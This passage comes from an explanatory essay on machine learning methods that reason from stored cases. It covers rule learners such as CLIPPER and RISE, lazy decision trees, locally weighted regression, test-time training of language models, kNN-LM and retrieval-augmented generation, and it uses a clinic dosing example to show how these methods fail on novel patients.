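bits per case. In the clinic's high-scoring group, which has five patients of five different ages, the charge for an age test is 0.4. C4.5 also requires at least two cases on each side of a split by default, so it cannot give the child a leaf of its own. The best age split it may consider puts the child with the 30-year-old and gains only 0.32, so the program rejects it. No kidney threshold gains enough to cover its charge either. The leaf therefore keeps the answer "standard dose", and the five-year-old gets the wrong treatment even after the clinic has added the correction and relearned the tree.

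The greatest safety advantage of a rule is that people can read it before relying on it. A doctor who reads "if the kidney score is above 57.5, give the standard dose" may well ask whether the rule applies to children before the clinic has treated any. The same doctor could look through a case base of several thousand records and not notice that it includes no children.

In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026), a language model writes such rules. The system, CLIPPER, prompts the model with up to 100 examples to write one rule as a short piece of code. It scores the rule on all the training data, gives more weight to examples that the rules so far handle badly, and prompts the model for another. The finished rules run without the language model. In the main comparison, on seven datasets, CLIPPER had a lower error rate at every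 training size than SLIPPER, an older rule learner, when both worked from samples of 100 examples. With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER's error rate was 22.5 per cent and SLIPPER's was 23.4 per cent. The median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the version of CLIPPER and the amount of data, which is few enough for a person to check.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's background knowledge, and they support this with tests in which arbitrary labels replaced the meaningful names in the data. Background knowledge could in principle supply a condition that the records lack, such as an age limit on an adult dose. Whether it would take effect depends on how the model writes the rule. CLIPPER gives each rule the weight

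$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p+\epsilon}{q+\epsilon}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the weighted shares of training examples that the rule covers correctly and incorrectly, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The rule "refer anyone under 18" covers none of the clinic's eight adults, so $p$ and $q$ are both 0, the weight is 0, and the rule has no effect. The rule "give the standard dose if the score is above 57.5 and the patient is at least 18" covers four adults correctly. It gets exactly the same weight as it would without the age condition. The data cannot favour either version, so the treatment of children depends on which one the language model happens to write.

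### Starting from cases and generalising them

One system can also combine rules and cases. Domingos's RISE treats a stored case as a very narrow rule. The 30-year-old's record becomes "age 30 to 30, kidney score 90 to 90: standard dose". RISE then finds the nearest case with the same answer that the rule doesn't yet cover, here the 40-year-old, and widens the rule just enough to include it, giving "age 30 to 40, kidney score 85 to 90".

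RISE keeps the change if the whole rule set classifies the training cases at least as accurately as before. To keep the test fair, it normally leaves out a case's own rule when classifying that case. It goes through all the rules, merging any that become identical, and repeats the process until accuracy stops rising. Some rules may end up broad while others remain single cases. To answer a query, RISE uses the nearest rule, treating any rule that covers the query as being at distance zero, and breaks ties by the Laplace score.

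Domingos compared RISE with PEBLS (a nearest-neighbour system), CN2 (a separate-and-conquer learner) and the version of C4.5 that turns trees into rules. He used 30 datasets, on subjects from heart disease to voting records. He adjusted the settings of all four systems on 15 of the datasets and kept the other 15 to test the systems on data that hadn't influenced those settings. For each dataset, the systems trained on a random two-thirds of the cases and classified the rest, and he averaged the results over 50 such splits.

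| System | Accuracy on the 15 test datasets | Accuracy on all 30 | Datasets on which RISE did better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 81.1% | 79.7% | |
| PEBLS (cases) | 79.4% | 78.3% | 20 / 8 |
| C4.5 (trees turned into rules) | 78.6% | 77.8% | 18 / 11 |
| CN2 (rules) | 76.2% | 76.4% | 20 / 9 |

RISE was more accurate than both PEBLS and CN2 on 14 of the 30 datasets, so it did more than match the better of the two. PEBLS and CN2 differed much more on some datasets than they did on average. PEBLS scored 90.6 per cent at recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where gene reading starts, against 72.0 for CN2. On liver disease, CN2 led by 66.8 to 61.2.

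Domingos also ran RISE with parts removed. When it used only the original cases, without generalising them, its average accuracy fell from 79.7 to 78.1 per cent. When it kept its rules but gave a default answer to test cases that no rule matched, accuracy fell to 67.9 per cent. RISE depends heavily on the nearest rule because its rules are narrow. On average across the 30 datasets, about 47 per cent of test cases matched no rule.

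That figure matters for safety as well as accuracy. The narrow rule "age 30 to 40" shows that nobody under 30 contributed to it, while the tree's threshold on kidney score does not. RISE would still give the five-year-old the standard dose, but it could also report that the child was 25 years outside the nearest rule. Reporting only that no rule matched would be much less useful, because that is true of nearly half of ordinary queries.

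None of these accuracy figures measures performance in novel situations. A random split draws the training and test cases from the same collection, so most test cases closely resemble cases in the training set. Suppose a clinic evaluates a system on random splits of 900 patients, one of them a child, with 300 patients in each test set. The child is in the test set in about a third of the splits, so a system that always treats the child wrongly loses only about 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy, far less than the gap between RISE and C4.5.

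Training on older records and testing on newer ones is a somewhat harder test than splitting the records at random. *TabReD* (2024) compared the two kinds of split on data stored in tables, using models that retrieve stored examples, neural networks that do not, and large collections of decision trees. The models ranked differently under the two splits. The tree collections did relatively better on random splits, possibly because random splits let them exploit clues about when each record was made. They may therefore cope less well when conditions change.

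## Fitting a model to a single query

A system can also wait for the query and then induce a rule or train a model for that query alone. Such a system is still lazy, but it does more than copy the nearest case or average several.

### Rules for one query

An eager decision tree has a path for every possible patient, but each patient follows only one. *Lazy Decision Trees* (Friedman, Kohavi and Yun, 1996) describes a program that builds only the path a query needs, after the query arrives. The program can leave out tests on any values missing from the query, whereas eager trees need more complicated methods to handle missing values.

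Waiting for the query also changes which test looks best. Information gain averages over all the groups that a test produces, including groups the query will never reach. The eager tree for the clinic's nine records tests the kidneys first, because the age threshold of 18.5 has a gain of only 0.10. A lazy program could instead choose the test that leaves the query's own group least mixed. For the five-year-old with a kidney score of 88, the age test leaves only the seven-year-old, whom a doctor referred, so the program can stop there with the right answer.

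But a kidney threshold of 87.5 does just as well by this standard. It puts the five-year-old with the 30-year-old, who scored 90 and got the standard dose. Both tests produce a group of one patient with an entropy of zero, but they lead to opposite answers. Requiring at least two patients in a group would rule out both tests, and the best remaining path leads to the standard dose. A path built for one query can be shorter than the matching branch of a general tree, but it may rest on very few cases.

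In *Lazy Induction of Descriptions for Relational Case-Based Learning*, Armengol and Plaza (2001) proposed a related method, LID, and applied it to identifying marine sponges and assessing diabetes risk. LID starts from a description so general that every stored case fits it. It then adds relevant features of the query until all the cases that still fit have the same answer, and it gives that answer.

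In *Usages of Generalization in Case-based Reasoning*, Armengol used LID to predict whether chemicals cause cancer. General models had predicted this poorly, which Armengol attributes to chemicals varying so much that the learned rules are too general. LID only has to find features that matter for the chemical it is classifying. It might start with "contains a benzene ring" and then add "has a nitro group attached". A chemist can read the finished description as the reason for the answer.

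A description that supports only one answer can leave out evidence for the other. Armengol therefore also describes a way to explain an answer when the most similar chemicals retrieved include both carcinogens and harmless ones. The system lists everything the new chemical shares with the carcinogens and, separately, everything it shares with the harmless chemicals.

An extension called C-LID stores the descriptions and uses them when LID doesn't reach a single answer for a later query. This makes it partly eager, because a description built for one chemical helps to classify others. Over time it accumulates a set of rules that covers only the kinds of chemical people have asked about.

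### Fitting a formula near the query

A lazy learner can also fit a formula to the cases around the query. In locally weighted regression, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, the learner chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$C(x) = \sum_i K(x_i, x)\, L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the formula $f$ fits case $i$, and $K$ is a weight that shrinks as the case gets further from the query $x$. *Locally Weighted Learning* (Atkeson, Moore and Schaal, 1997) gives $K = e^{-d^2}$ as a typical choice, where $d$ is the distance. If $K$ were 1 for every case, the expression would describe ordinary eager training.

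The squares of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, used as stored cases, show how this differs from averaging. For the square of 4, averaging the stored answers with these weights gives 3.98, and no weighted average could exceed 4, the largest stored answer. A straight line fitted with the same weights gives about 10, which is closer to the true answer of 16.

A low total weight can serve as a warning, like a large distance to the nearest case. The total is 1.77 for the query 0.5 but only 0.018 for the query 4. The fitted line doesn't show this difference, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the best line unchanged. To give the warning, a system has to report the total weight as well as the answer.

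Atkeson and colleagues wanted such methods for robots that learn as they move. Training an eager network on new data can spoil what it had learned about other situations. A local learner avoids this because it stores new cases without changing the old ones. But its results depend critically on the distance function, just as the clinic's answers depended on whether it recorded age in years or months.

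In *Local Learning Algorithms*, Bottou and Vapnik (1992) trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, then retrained its last layer for each new image, using the stored images that most resembled it pixel by pixel. Retraining the whole network each time would have been too slow.

Bottou and Vapnik described the design problem as a balance between locality (how close a case must be to count) and capacity (how varied the available functions are). Their analysis suggested that neither plain nearest-neighbour methods nor a single global classifier strikes the best balance. Local training reduced the errors, and they reported that the system also became much better at rejecting images, a form of abstention. In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalls an error rate of 3.3 per cent on a benchmark of postal digits, better than any earlier system, but calls the algorithm "quite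 slow". Three months later a colleague reached 2.5 per cent by another method.

Vapnik concluded from this line of work that someone solving a particular problem should not solve a more general one on the way. *Problems of Empirical Inference Science* dates this principle to 1995. For instance, a person who needs a function's values at a few points doesn't have to estimate the whole function. Vapnik calls reasoning directly from the examples to those points "transduction".

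Vapnik's evidence comes from a 2001 competition to predict which molecules would bind to a target. A classifier trained on the labelled molecules scored 74.5 per cent, and a version that also used the unlabelled test molecules scored 82.3 per cent. However, the better version used all 634 test molecules at once. About 24 per cent of them were binders, compared with 2 per cent of the training molecules, so having the whole batch may have helped the classifier adjust to the change. A clinic with one child to treat has no such batch, and the result doesn't show that a system gains simply by answering a narrower question.

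### Training a language model on similar text

Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, applied local learning to language models. Test-time training means updating a model's weights for one query before answering it. Their case base was the training portion of the Pile, a public collection of text, split into 210 million sequences. A separate network computed an embedding for each sequence, and the search ran across 180 servers. Finding a query's neighbours took 1.35 seconds on average.

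The system then trained the language model on each neighbour in turn, with one gradient step per neighbour, or several if the neighbour was too long to fit into the model whole. A gradient step is a small change to the weights that makes the training text more probable. Training on the nearest neighbour first worked much better than training on it last, possibly because the first step is the largest and so should use the best example. After each query, the system reset the weights to their original values.

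Hardt and Sun measured the results in bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Training on 50 neighbours reduced it by about 20 per cent, and most of the gain came from the first 20 neighbours. On computer code, the reduction was more than 60 per cent for GPT-2, whose original training data contained little code. GPT-Neo, which had already been trained on the whole Pile, improved less.

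One possible objection is that the system searched for neighbours using the same text it then had to predict. Hardt and Sun checked this by searching with the first half of each text and testing on the second half. Bits per byte fell to 83 per cent of the original figure instead of 82, so the overlap explained little of the gain. Most of the queries were still not novel, and about 4 per cent of a sample of held-out texts had a nearly exact match in the case base.

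### Choosing neighbours that add something

The nearest neighbours often repeat one another, which wastes training steps. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how old Michael Jordan is and how many children he has. The two nearest sentences give his age and his date of birth. The paper's method, SIFT, instead picks one sentence about his age and one about his children.

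SIFT picks examples one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces an estimate of the remaining uncertainty about the response:

$$\sigma_X^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_X(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_X + \lambda' \mathbf{I})^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}_X(x)$$

Here $k$ is the similarity of two embeddings, and $X$ is the set of examples chosen so far. The list $\mathbf{k}_X(x)$ contains their similarities to the query, and the matrix $\mathbf{K}_X$, which discounts repetition, contains their similarities to one another. The number $\lambda'$ is a setting, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix.

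Suppose the question about Jordan has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), every sentence about his age has (1, 0), and a sentence about his children has (0, 1). Similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, so each age sentence scores 0.8 and the children sentence scores 0.6. The uncertainty starts at 1. With $\lambda' = 0.1$, one age sentence lowers it to 0.42. A second age sentence would lower it only to 0.39, but the children sentence would lower it to 0.09, so SIFT selects the children sentence. A larger $\lambda'$ favours relevance over variety, and at $\lambda' = 10$ SIFT would select the second age sentence instead.

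If the case base contained nothing about Jordan's children, the uncertainty could never fall below 0.36, however many age sentences SIFT added. The method can therefore signal that the case base lacks part of the answer. In the experiments, the uncertainty estimates predicted how much the training would help, so the system could spend less time on queries with little to gain. But the formula uses only the embeddings of the examples, so a false sentence giving Jordan's age as 16 would lower the uncertainty as much as a true one with the same embedding.

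Khamis and Maalouf (2026) made the selection faster in *Efficient Test-Time Finetuning of LLMs via Convex Reconstruction and Gradient Caching*. Their method, HullFT, selects a small set of examples whose weighted average embedding is close to the query's. It tends to skip near-copies of examples already in the set because they barely bring the average closer. Examples with large weights appear several times in training, and HullFT saves time by reusing the gradient from one repetition for the next.

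In tests on GPT-2 with 12 parts of the Pile, each method had 1.75 seconds per query to choose examples and train on them. HullFT reduced bits per byte to 74.5 per cent of the original figure, compared with 78.3 for SIFT and 78.4 for plain nearest neighbours. Plain nearest neighbours did slightly better than HullFT on mathematics, and HullFT's overall advantage disappeared once the time per query exceeded about 4.5 seconds.

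### Why specialising helps

Training on code improved GPT-2 because the code was new to it, but that does not explain why a model should gain from training again on data it has already learned from. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, propose that even large models are too small to represent everything at once. A model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and weights that suit one interfere with another. Only a few concepts matter near any one query, and training on the query's neighbours lets the model get those right at the expense of the rest. Likewise, in the squares example, fitting a new line near each query helps when the eager learner can use only straight lines, but adds nothing once it can use quadratics.

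To test the idea, Hübotter and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They took image embeddings of 512 numbers and trained a second network to describe each one using 16 of 4,096 possible concepts. They then rebuilt the embeddings from those concepts. A single classifier trained on all the rebuilt embeddings was right 71.26 per cent of the time. Training a new classifier for each test image, on its 50 nearest neighbours, raised this to 72.56 per cent. With the original embeddings, the same change raised accuracy from 78.33 to 79.39 per cent.

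The 50 neighbours of an image had about 180 active concepts between them. A local classifier that could use only about 40 of these did just as well, which supports the claim that few concepts matter near a query.

Their theory compares the two approaches in a simplified setting. With $d_1$ concepts squeezed into $d_2$ dimensions, they construct an example in which the average squared error of the global model is

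$$1 - \frac{d_2}{d_1}$$

With 4,096 concepts in 512 dimensions, this is 0.875, hardly better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. For the local model, the squared error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2\, s \log(d_1/s)}{k}$$

where $\sigma^2$ now measures the noise in the answers, $s$ is the number of concepts active at once and $k$ is the number of neighbours. Adding neighbours lowers this limit, but only while they share the query's few relevant concepts. The experiments showed the same trade-off, because too few neighbours gave noisy results and too many brought in irrelevant concepts.

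The theory implies that larger models should gain less from test-time training. The gain over ordinary training did shrink with model size on handwritten digits, on ImageNet and on text from the Pile, where the language models ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Both the theory and these experiments concern queries that resemble the training data, so they don't show that specialising helps with a novel query, whose neighbours may share none of its concepts.

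### Training on a single hard problem

A system can also generate its own examples for test-time training instead of taking them from a case base. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier versions of each problem and trained on those. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) had a model train on its own attempts at one unsolved problem.

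The TTT-Discover method used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 512 candidate solutions as code, a program scored them, and training made the model more likely to produce solutions like the best ones. Later attempts could build on earlier ones. The researchers needed only one excellent solution, so they designed the training to favour the highest scores, whereas most training of this sort tries to raise the average. A run cost about $500.

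On a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955 about splitting a set of whole numbers in two, the method lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also wrote a program for a graphics chip that ran in 1,161 microseconds, against 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. Without training, the same model's best program from 25,600 attempts took 5,390 microseconds. In a separate comparison, the model's best program took 2,061 microseconds when it built on earlier attempts without training, and 1,203 with the full method. The method fell short of the best known result on another mathematical problem, an inequality, and failed to beat the top human entries in a second chip-programming competition.

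These problems were deliberately unfamiliar, but a bad attempt did little harm because a program could reject it. This protection depends on how well the score measures what matters. One reviewer warned that the winning chip program's use of low-precision numbers might cause trouble in full workloads. Another noted that a better score at cleaning up cell data might not lead to better biology. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also say that the method works only where a program can give partial credit. That excludes most medical decisions, including the five-year-old's dose, since nobody could safely try 25,600 doses on the child.

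### Whether one query is all that matters

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue for test-time training on the grounds that a fixed model has to be ready for every possible future, which limits how good it can be at any one. Since only one will happen, it makes sense to wait and train for that one.

This argument is convincing for a single valuable problem but less so for a service that answers many queries, because those queries do arrive and a test-time learner has to train again for each one. At two seconds each, a million queries would keep one graphics processor busy for 23 days, even with GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The specialised model also gets most of its ability from earlier, eager training. On ImageNet, local training added only 1.3 percentage points.

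Poor neighbours are a more serious problem for safety. Suppose the clinic uses a language model that has learned from textbooks that children need smaller doses. Before answering about the five-year-old, it trains on the four nearest of the original eight records, all for adults on the standard dose. This training could weaken what the model learned about children's doses and lead it to recommend the standard dose.

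Hübotter and colleagues found that specialising can do this kind of damage. They took ten of the classifiers they had trained for individual queries and tested them on all the other queries. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 36 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for the general classifier. On ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 77.0 per cent. A specialised model can therefore be much worse than the general one if it was trained on the wrong neighbours.

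More training is not always better. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that training on the prompt alone is often unstable in practice. In its simplified mathematical setting, the benefit of training depends partly on whether the updates change the model in directions that connect the prompt to the query.

Another difficulty is that the specialised model doesn't exist until the query arrives, so nobody can inspect it in advance the way a doctor could inspect the clinic's decision tree. Engineers can test the whole procedure on sample queries, but the results are little guide to how it will perform on a query whose neighbours are unlike those of any sample query. Adding or deleting records can also change the model fitted for the next patient.

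Some checks are still possible after the query arrives. LID's description is short enough for a chemist to read before acting on the answer. A test-time learner produces only altered weights, but the clinic could have the model answer both before and after training and send the case to a doctor if the answers differ. This would catch cases where adult records overrode the textbook knowledge, but not cases where the model gave the same wrong answer both times. Resetting the weights after each query limits the harm of a bad update to one answer. But the records that caused the bad update stay in the case base and will cause another when a similar patient arrives.

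## Language models that look up similar text

A language model can also use stored text without changing its weights. Similar passages can help determine each word as the model writes, or they can be included in its input before it answers.

### Letting neighbours vote on the next word

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which may be a whole word or only part of one. It turns the text so far, called the context, into a vector and uses that vector to give every possible next token a probability. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) added a case base to this process in *Generalization through Memorization*. Their system, kNN-LM, has a datastore with one entry for every token in a collection of text. Each entry pairs the vector for a context with the token that came next. For example, the sentence "The batter turned blue" adds an entry that pairs the vector for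 "The batter turned" with "blue". Building the datastore requires no training, only one pass of the model over the collection to produce the vectors.

To predict a word, the system computes the vector for the new context and finds the 1,024 nearest stored vectors. One of the datastores had 103 million entries, too many to check one by one. The system therefore groups the entries into 4,096 clusters beforehand and searches only the 32 clusters closest to the query, which means it can miss some true neighbours. Each neighbour then votes for its stored word, and closer neighbours count for more:

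$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y|x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} e^{-d(c_i,\,x)}\,[\,v_i = y\,]}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} e^{-d(c_i,\,x)}}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbours, $d$ is the distance from a stored context $c_i$ to the query $x$, and the bracket equals 1 if the stored word $v_i$ is $y$ and 0 otherwise. Finally, the system mixes the neighbours' prediction with the model's own:

$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}$$

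Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The patient is five, so the doctor decided to". On its own, it gives "treat" a probability of 0.60 and "refer" 0.30. The system finds three neighbours. The closest, at a distance of 1, continued with "refer", and the other two, at distances of 2 and 3, continued with "treat". The neighbours' probability for "refer" is

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-2}+e^{-3}} = 0.67$$

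With $\lambda = 0.25$, the final probability of "refer" is 0.39 and that of "treat" is 0.53, so the model's original choice, "treat", is still the more likely word. With $\lambda = 0.65$, "refer" is more likely, at 0.54 to 0.43. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best when the datastore held the model's own training text, and 0.65 when the task involved a kind of text the model had not trained on. Engineers choose $\lambda$ in advance by testing values on sample text, and the system uses the same value for every query.

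A fixed $\lambda$ limits how much a stored correction can change the prediction. If the model had given "treat" a probability of 0.90, then at $\lambda = 0.25$ no set of neighbours could bring the combined probability below 0.675. Like locally weighted regression, the formula also doesn't show how unfamiliar a query is, because adding 100 to all three distances leaves the neighbours' probabilities unchanged.

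### What the neighbours contribute

Researchers usually score such systems by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct words higher probabilities. A perplexity of 16 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, adding the datastore lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, although the datastore held only text the model had trained on.

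Adding new text helped more. A model trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and training the same kind of model on about 3 billion words lowered this to 15.17. But the model trained on 100 million words reached 13.73 when it could look up neighbours in the 3 billion. In another test, a model trained on Wikipedia predicted text from books. A datastore of books lowered its perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47, but a model trained on books reached 11.89.

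Looking up text can improve a model's predictions even when the model has already learned from that text, which is puzzling. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, tested whether the gain comes from combining predictions based on two vectors representing the context. They replaced the datastore with a second trained output layer, the part of a network that turns a vector into word probabilities. Like the datastore, the new layer used a vector from slightly earlier in the network than the one the model normally predicts from. Mixing the two layers' predictions lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, compared with 19.10 for the datastore. A little over half of the gain therefore came from combining the two vectors' predictions, without stored cases.

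Xu and colleagues also found that approximate search worked better than exact search, possibly because its small errors made the system less likely to rely too heavily on particular neighbours. In some versions of the system, how steeply a neighbour's vote fell with distance also mattered. These explanations apply to a datastore of text the model had already seen, so they don't account for the benefit of adding new text, such as the books.

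### Why rare words get worse

Khandelwal and colleagues examined individual predictions and found that the datastore seemed to help most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. People often expect stored cases to help in this way, because a datastore keeps rare events that a model might not retain. The claim is still common, and the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) says that kNN-LM substantially improves the prediction of rare tokens.

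*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim systematically and found the opposite. The researchers used GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained without Wikipedia, and gave it a datastore of 117 million tokens from Wikipedia. Perplexity fell from 14.37 to 10.74 on the standard test text. Because that text shares much of its vocabulary with the datastore, they also divided the articles differently, to put more rare words in the test set. Perplexity then fell less, from 17.30 to 15.68.

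They used the second test set to compare the probabilities that the model and the neighbours gave to each correct word. The final prediction is a weighted average, so the neighbours help only if they give the correct word a higher probability than the model does. On average, they did so only for words that appeared roughly 100,000 times or more in the datastore. For rarer words they made the prediction worse, most clearly for those that appeared fewer than 1,000 times. Four of the words show the pattern. The last column applies the $\lambda$ of 0.25 that the researchers used:

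| Correct next word | Times in datastore | Found among the 1,024 neighbours | Model's probability | Neighbours' probability | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 60% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 52% | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| recommendation | 966 | 57% | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| song | 67,141 | 99% | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The main problem is that the search often misses rare words. For words with fewer than ten entries in the datastore, the correct word was absent from all 1,024 neighbours more than half the time. The neighbours then give it a probability of zero, and the mixture cuts the model's own probability by a quarter. Retrieving more neighbours finds the correct word more often, but it also adds more neighbours that predict the wrong word.

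The search misses rare words partly because their entries are scattered unevenly and surrounded by entries for other words. A new context that calls for a rare word may therefore not be near any of that word's entries. For words that appeared fewer than ten times, an entry's nearest neighbour usually led to a different word. In one test sentence about FreeBSD, an operating system, the three nearest neighbours predicted "the", "Perl" and "a".

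Compression makes the problem worse. To save space, the system stores an approximation of each vector, built from a limited set of standard pieces. The approximation is less accurate for rare words, and predictions tended to worsen more where the error was larger, though the correlation was weak (−0.20).

Changing the number of neighbours or how steeply their weight fell with distance did not solve the problem, and two smaller versions of GPT-2 gave similar results. Nishida and colleagues also checked rare contexts, as distinct from rare words, and found no special benefit there either. They did not test a model on text like its own training data, where the pattern might differ.

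These results count against the general claim that stored cases improve predictions of rare events. A rare case helps only if the search finds it and more common cases don't outvote it. The clinic's single record of a seven-year-old could correct the answer for a five-year-old because no adult was nearly as close in age. In a space of 1,600 learned dimensions, such as GPT2-XL's, a rare case may not be so well separated from the common ones.

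### Finding the answer without working it out

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, asked whether lower perplexity leads to better answers. They tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters with a datastore of general text or one of mathematics textbooks. Perplexity fell when the datastore matched the test text. Accuracy often improved slightly on simple tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive, but generally fell on tasks that needed reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B's score dropped from 14.8 to 12.1 per cent with the general datastore.

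One question was which actor starred in the television series *Stargate SG-1* and also made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. Without neighbours, the model correctly answered Don S. Davis. Adding neighbours, which came from passages about *Stargate* alone, changed the answer to Michael Shanks, another cast member. A neighbour can supply a word that fits part of the question, but it provides no way to check that word against a fact in another passage.

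To rule out poor retrieval as the only cause, the researchers made sure the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy rose from 56 to 96 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but only from 25 to 50 per cent on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small by current standards and could use their neighbours only as votes on the next word.

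### Putting the passages in the model's input

The more common method today is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*. They divided 639 million documents into 1.9 billion passages and computed an embedding for each passage. For each question, the system runs a quick approximate search, then reranks the results with more precise embeddings. It puts the best three or ten passages before the question, with the most relevant one last.

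A model that reads passages can compare them, combine them or ignore them. With the *Stargate* question, it could check one cast list against the other. A kNN-LM receives only its neighbours' next words and distances, not their text. Passages are also easier to check, because a person can read three passages but not 1,024 neighbours for every word of an answer. But the passages show only what the model was given, and it may use a retrieved case in an unexpected way, as Yao and colleagues found with approval decisions.

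Storing passages also takes far less space than storing a vector for each token. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) reports that a kNN-LM datastore needs $2d + 4$ bytes per token, where $d$ is the length of the vector. With 1,024 numbers per vector, that is 2,052 bytes, compared with about 3.6 bytes for the text and a keyword index. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) avoids the search by training a small network to approximate the corrections that neighbours would make. This turns a lazy method into an eager one, so deleting a stored text would no longer change the answer.

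Researchers used to think that retrieved passages helped with facts but not with reasoning. Lyu and colleagues attribute this partly to poor collections of text. When Llama 3.1 8B retrieved passages from their collection of 380 billion words, drawn from filtered web pages, textbooks, papers and other material, its score rose from 39.8 to 53.1 per cent on MMLU Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and from 46.9 to 55.9 per cent on competition mathematics. Wikipedia alone raised the MMLU Pro score to at most 43.0 per cent.

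For models trained to reason at length before answering, the kind of text matters even more. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and two other models on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 86.7 per cent without retrieval and between 83.3 and 91.7 per cent with retrieval from general collections. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 78.3 to 63.3 per cent when given passages from mathematical web pages.

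The researchers then retrieved from records of how an older model had worked through 59,000 other problems. Short extracts from these records raised GPT-5's score to 91.7 per cent, the same as the best general collection. Rewriting the records as warnings about likely mistakes raised it to 93.3 per cent, a difference of less than two problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash rose much more, from 53.3 to 83.3 per cent, with records rewritten as key ideas. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and current models may have less to gain on problems like these.

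When the datastore held only the older model's final solutions, GPT-5's score fell to 81.7 per cent. This fits the idea behind replay in case-based reasoning, that an old solution is worth storing together with the steps and reasons that led to it. The advantage was less consistent on science and programming questions. Arabzadeh and colleagues caution that all three subjects involve similar ways of solving problems, so their tests provide little evidence about unfamiliar fields.

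Retrieval remains useful to reasoning models when they lack a fact. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) notes that such models reason well from known facts but struggle when they need outside information. It proposes training a system to decide at each step whether to search and for what. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) similarly has the model state the smaller question it is working on, then inserts stored procedures for answering that question into the model's reasoning.

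### Storing more text or training a larger model

A developer with a large collection of text can train on it, store it for retrieval, or do both. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, measured the trade-off by training models with between 30 million and 3 billion parameters and varying how much text each could retrieve from. They fitted the formula

$$L = P - \frac{C\,\log(1+\eta R)}{N^{\delta}\,(T/10)^{\zeta}}$$

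Here $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the correct answer, and $P$ is the value of $L$ without retrieval. $N$ is the number of parameters and $R$ is the number of tokens in the datastore, both in billions, and $T$ is the number of training tokens per parameter. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, $\delta$ was 0.81. For two models with the same $T$, one that is one-tenth the size of the other therefore gains about 6.5 times as much from the same datastore.

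The logarithm means that each further addition to the datastore helps less. In the median case, a datastore with one token per parameter gave 91 per cent of the largest gain observed. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that would be 3 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the text on the web.

Small models gained the most in the probability they gave to the correct answer, but larger models generally gained more in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A passage can make the correct answer more probable without making it more probable than the wrong ones, and larger models were better at using passages to choose between the options.

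In a separate test, the researchers gave models with at least 728 million parameters a datastore of text already used to train them. Retrieving from it produced 72 to 92 per cent of the gain from new text. Much of the benefit of retrieval therefore came from making old information easier to use, as with the model that had learned "Plato taught Aristotle" but failed to produce the answer when asked who taught Aristotle. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) likewise estimate in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* that retrieving from training data improved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as much as training with about five times the computation.

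New text can still matter. Singh and colleagues took theirs from the same web collection as the training text, so both probably covered many of the same subjects. By contrast, a hospital that adds records of a newly discovered disease gives its model information that older text could not supply.

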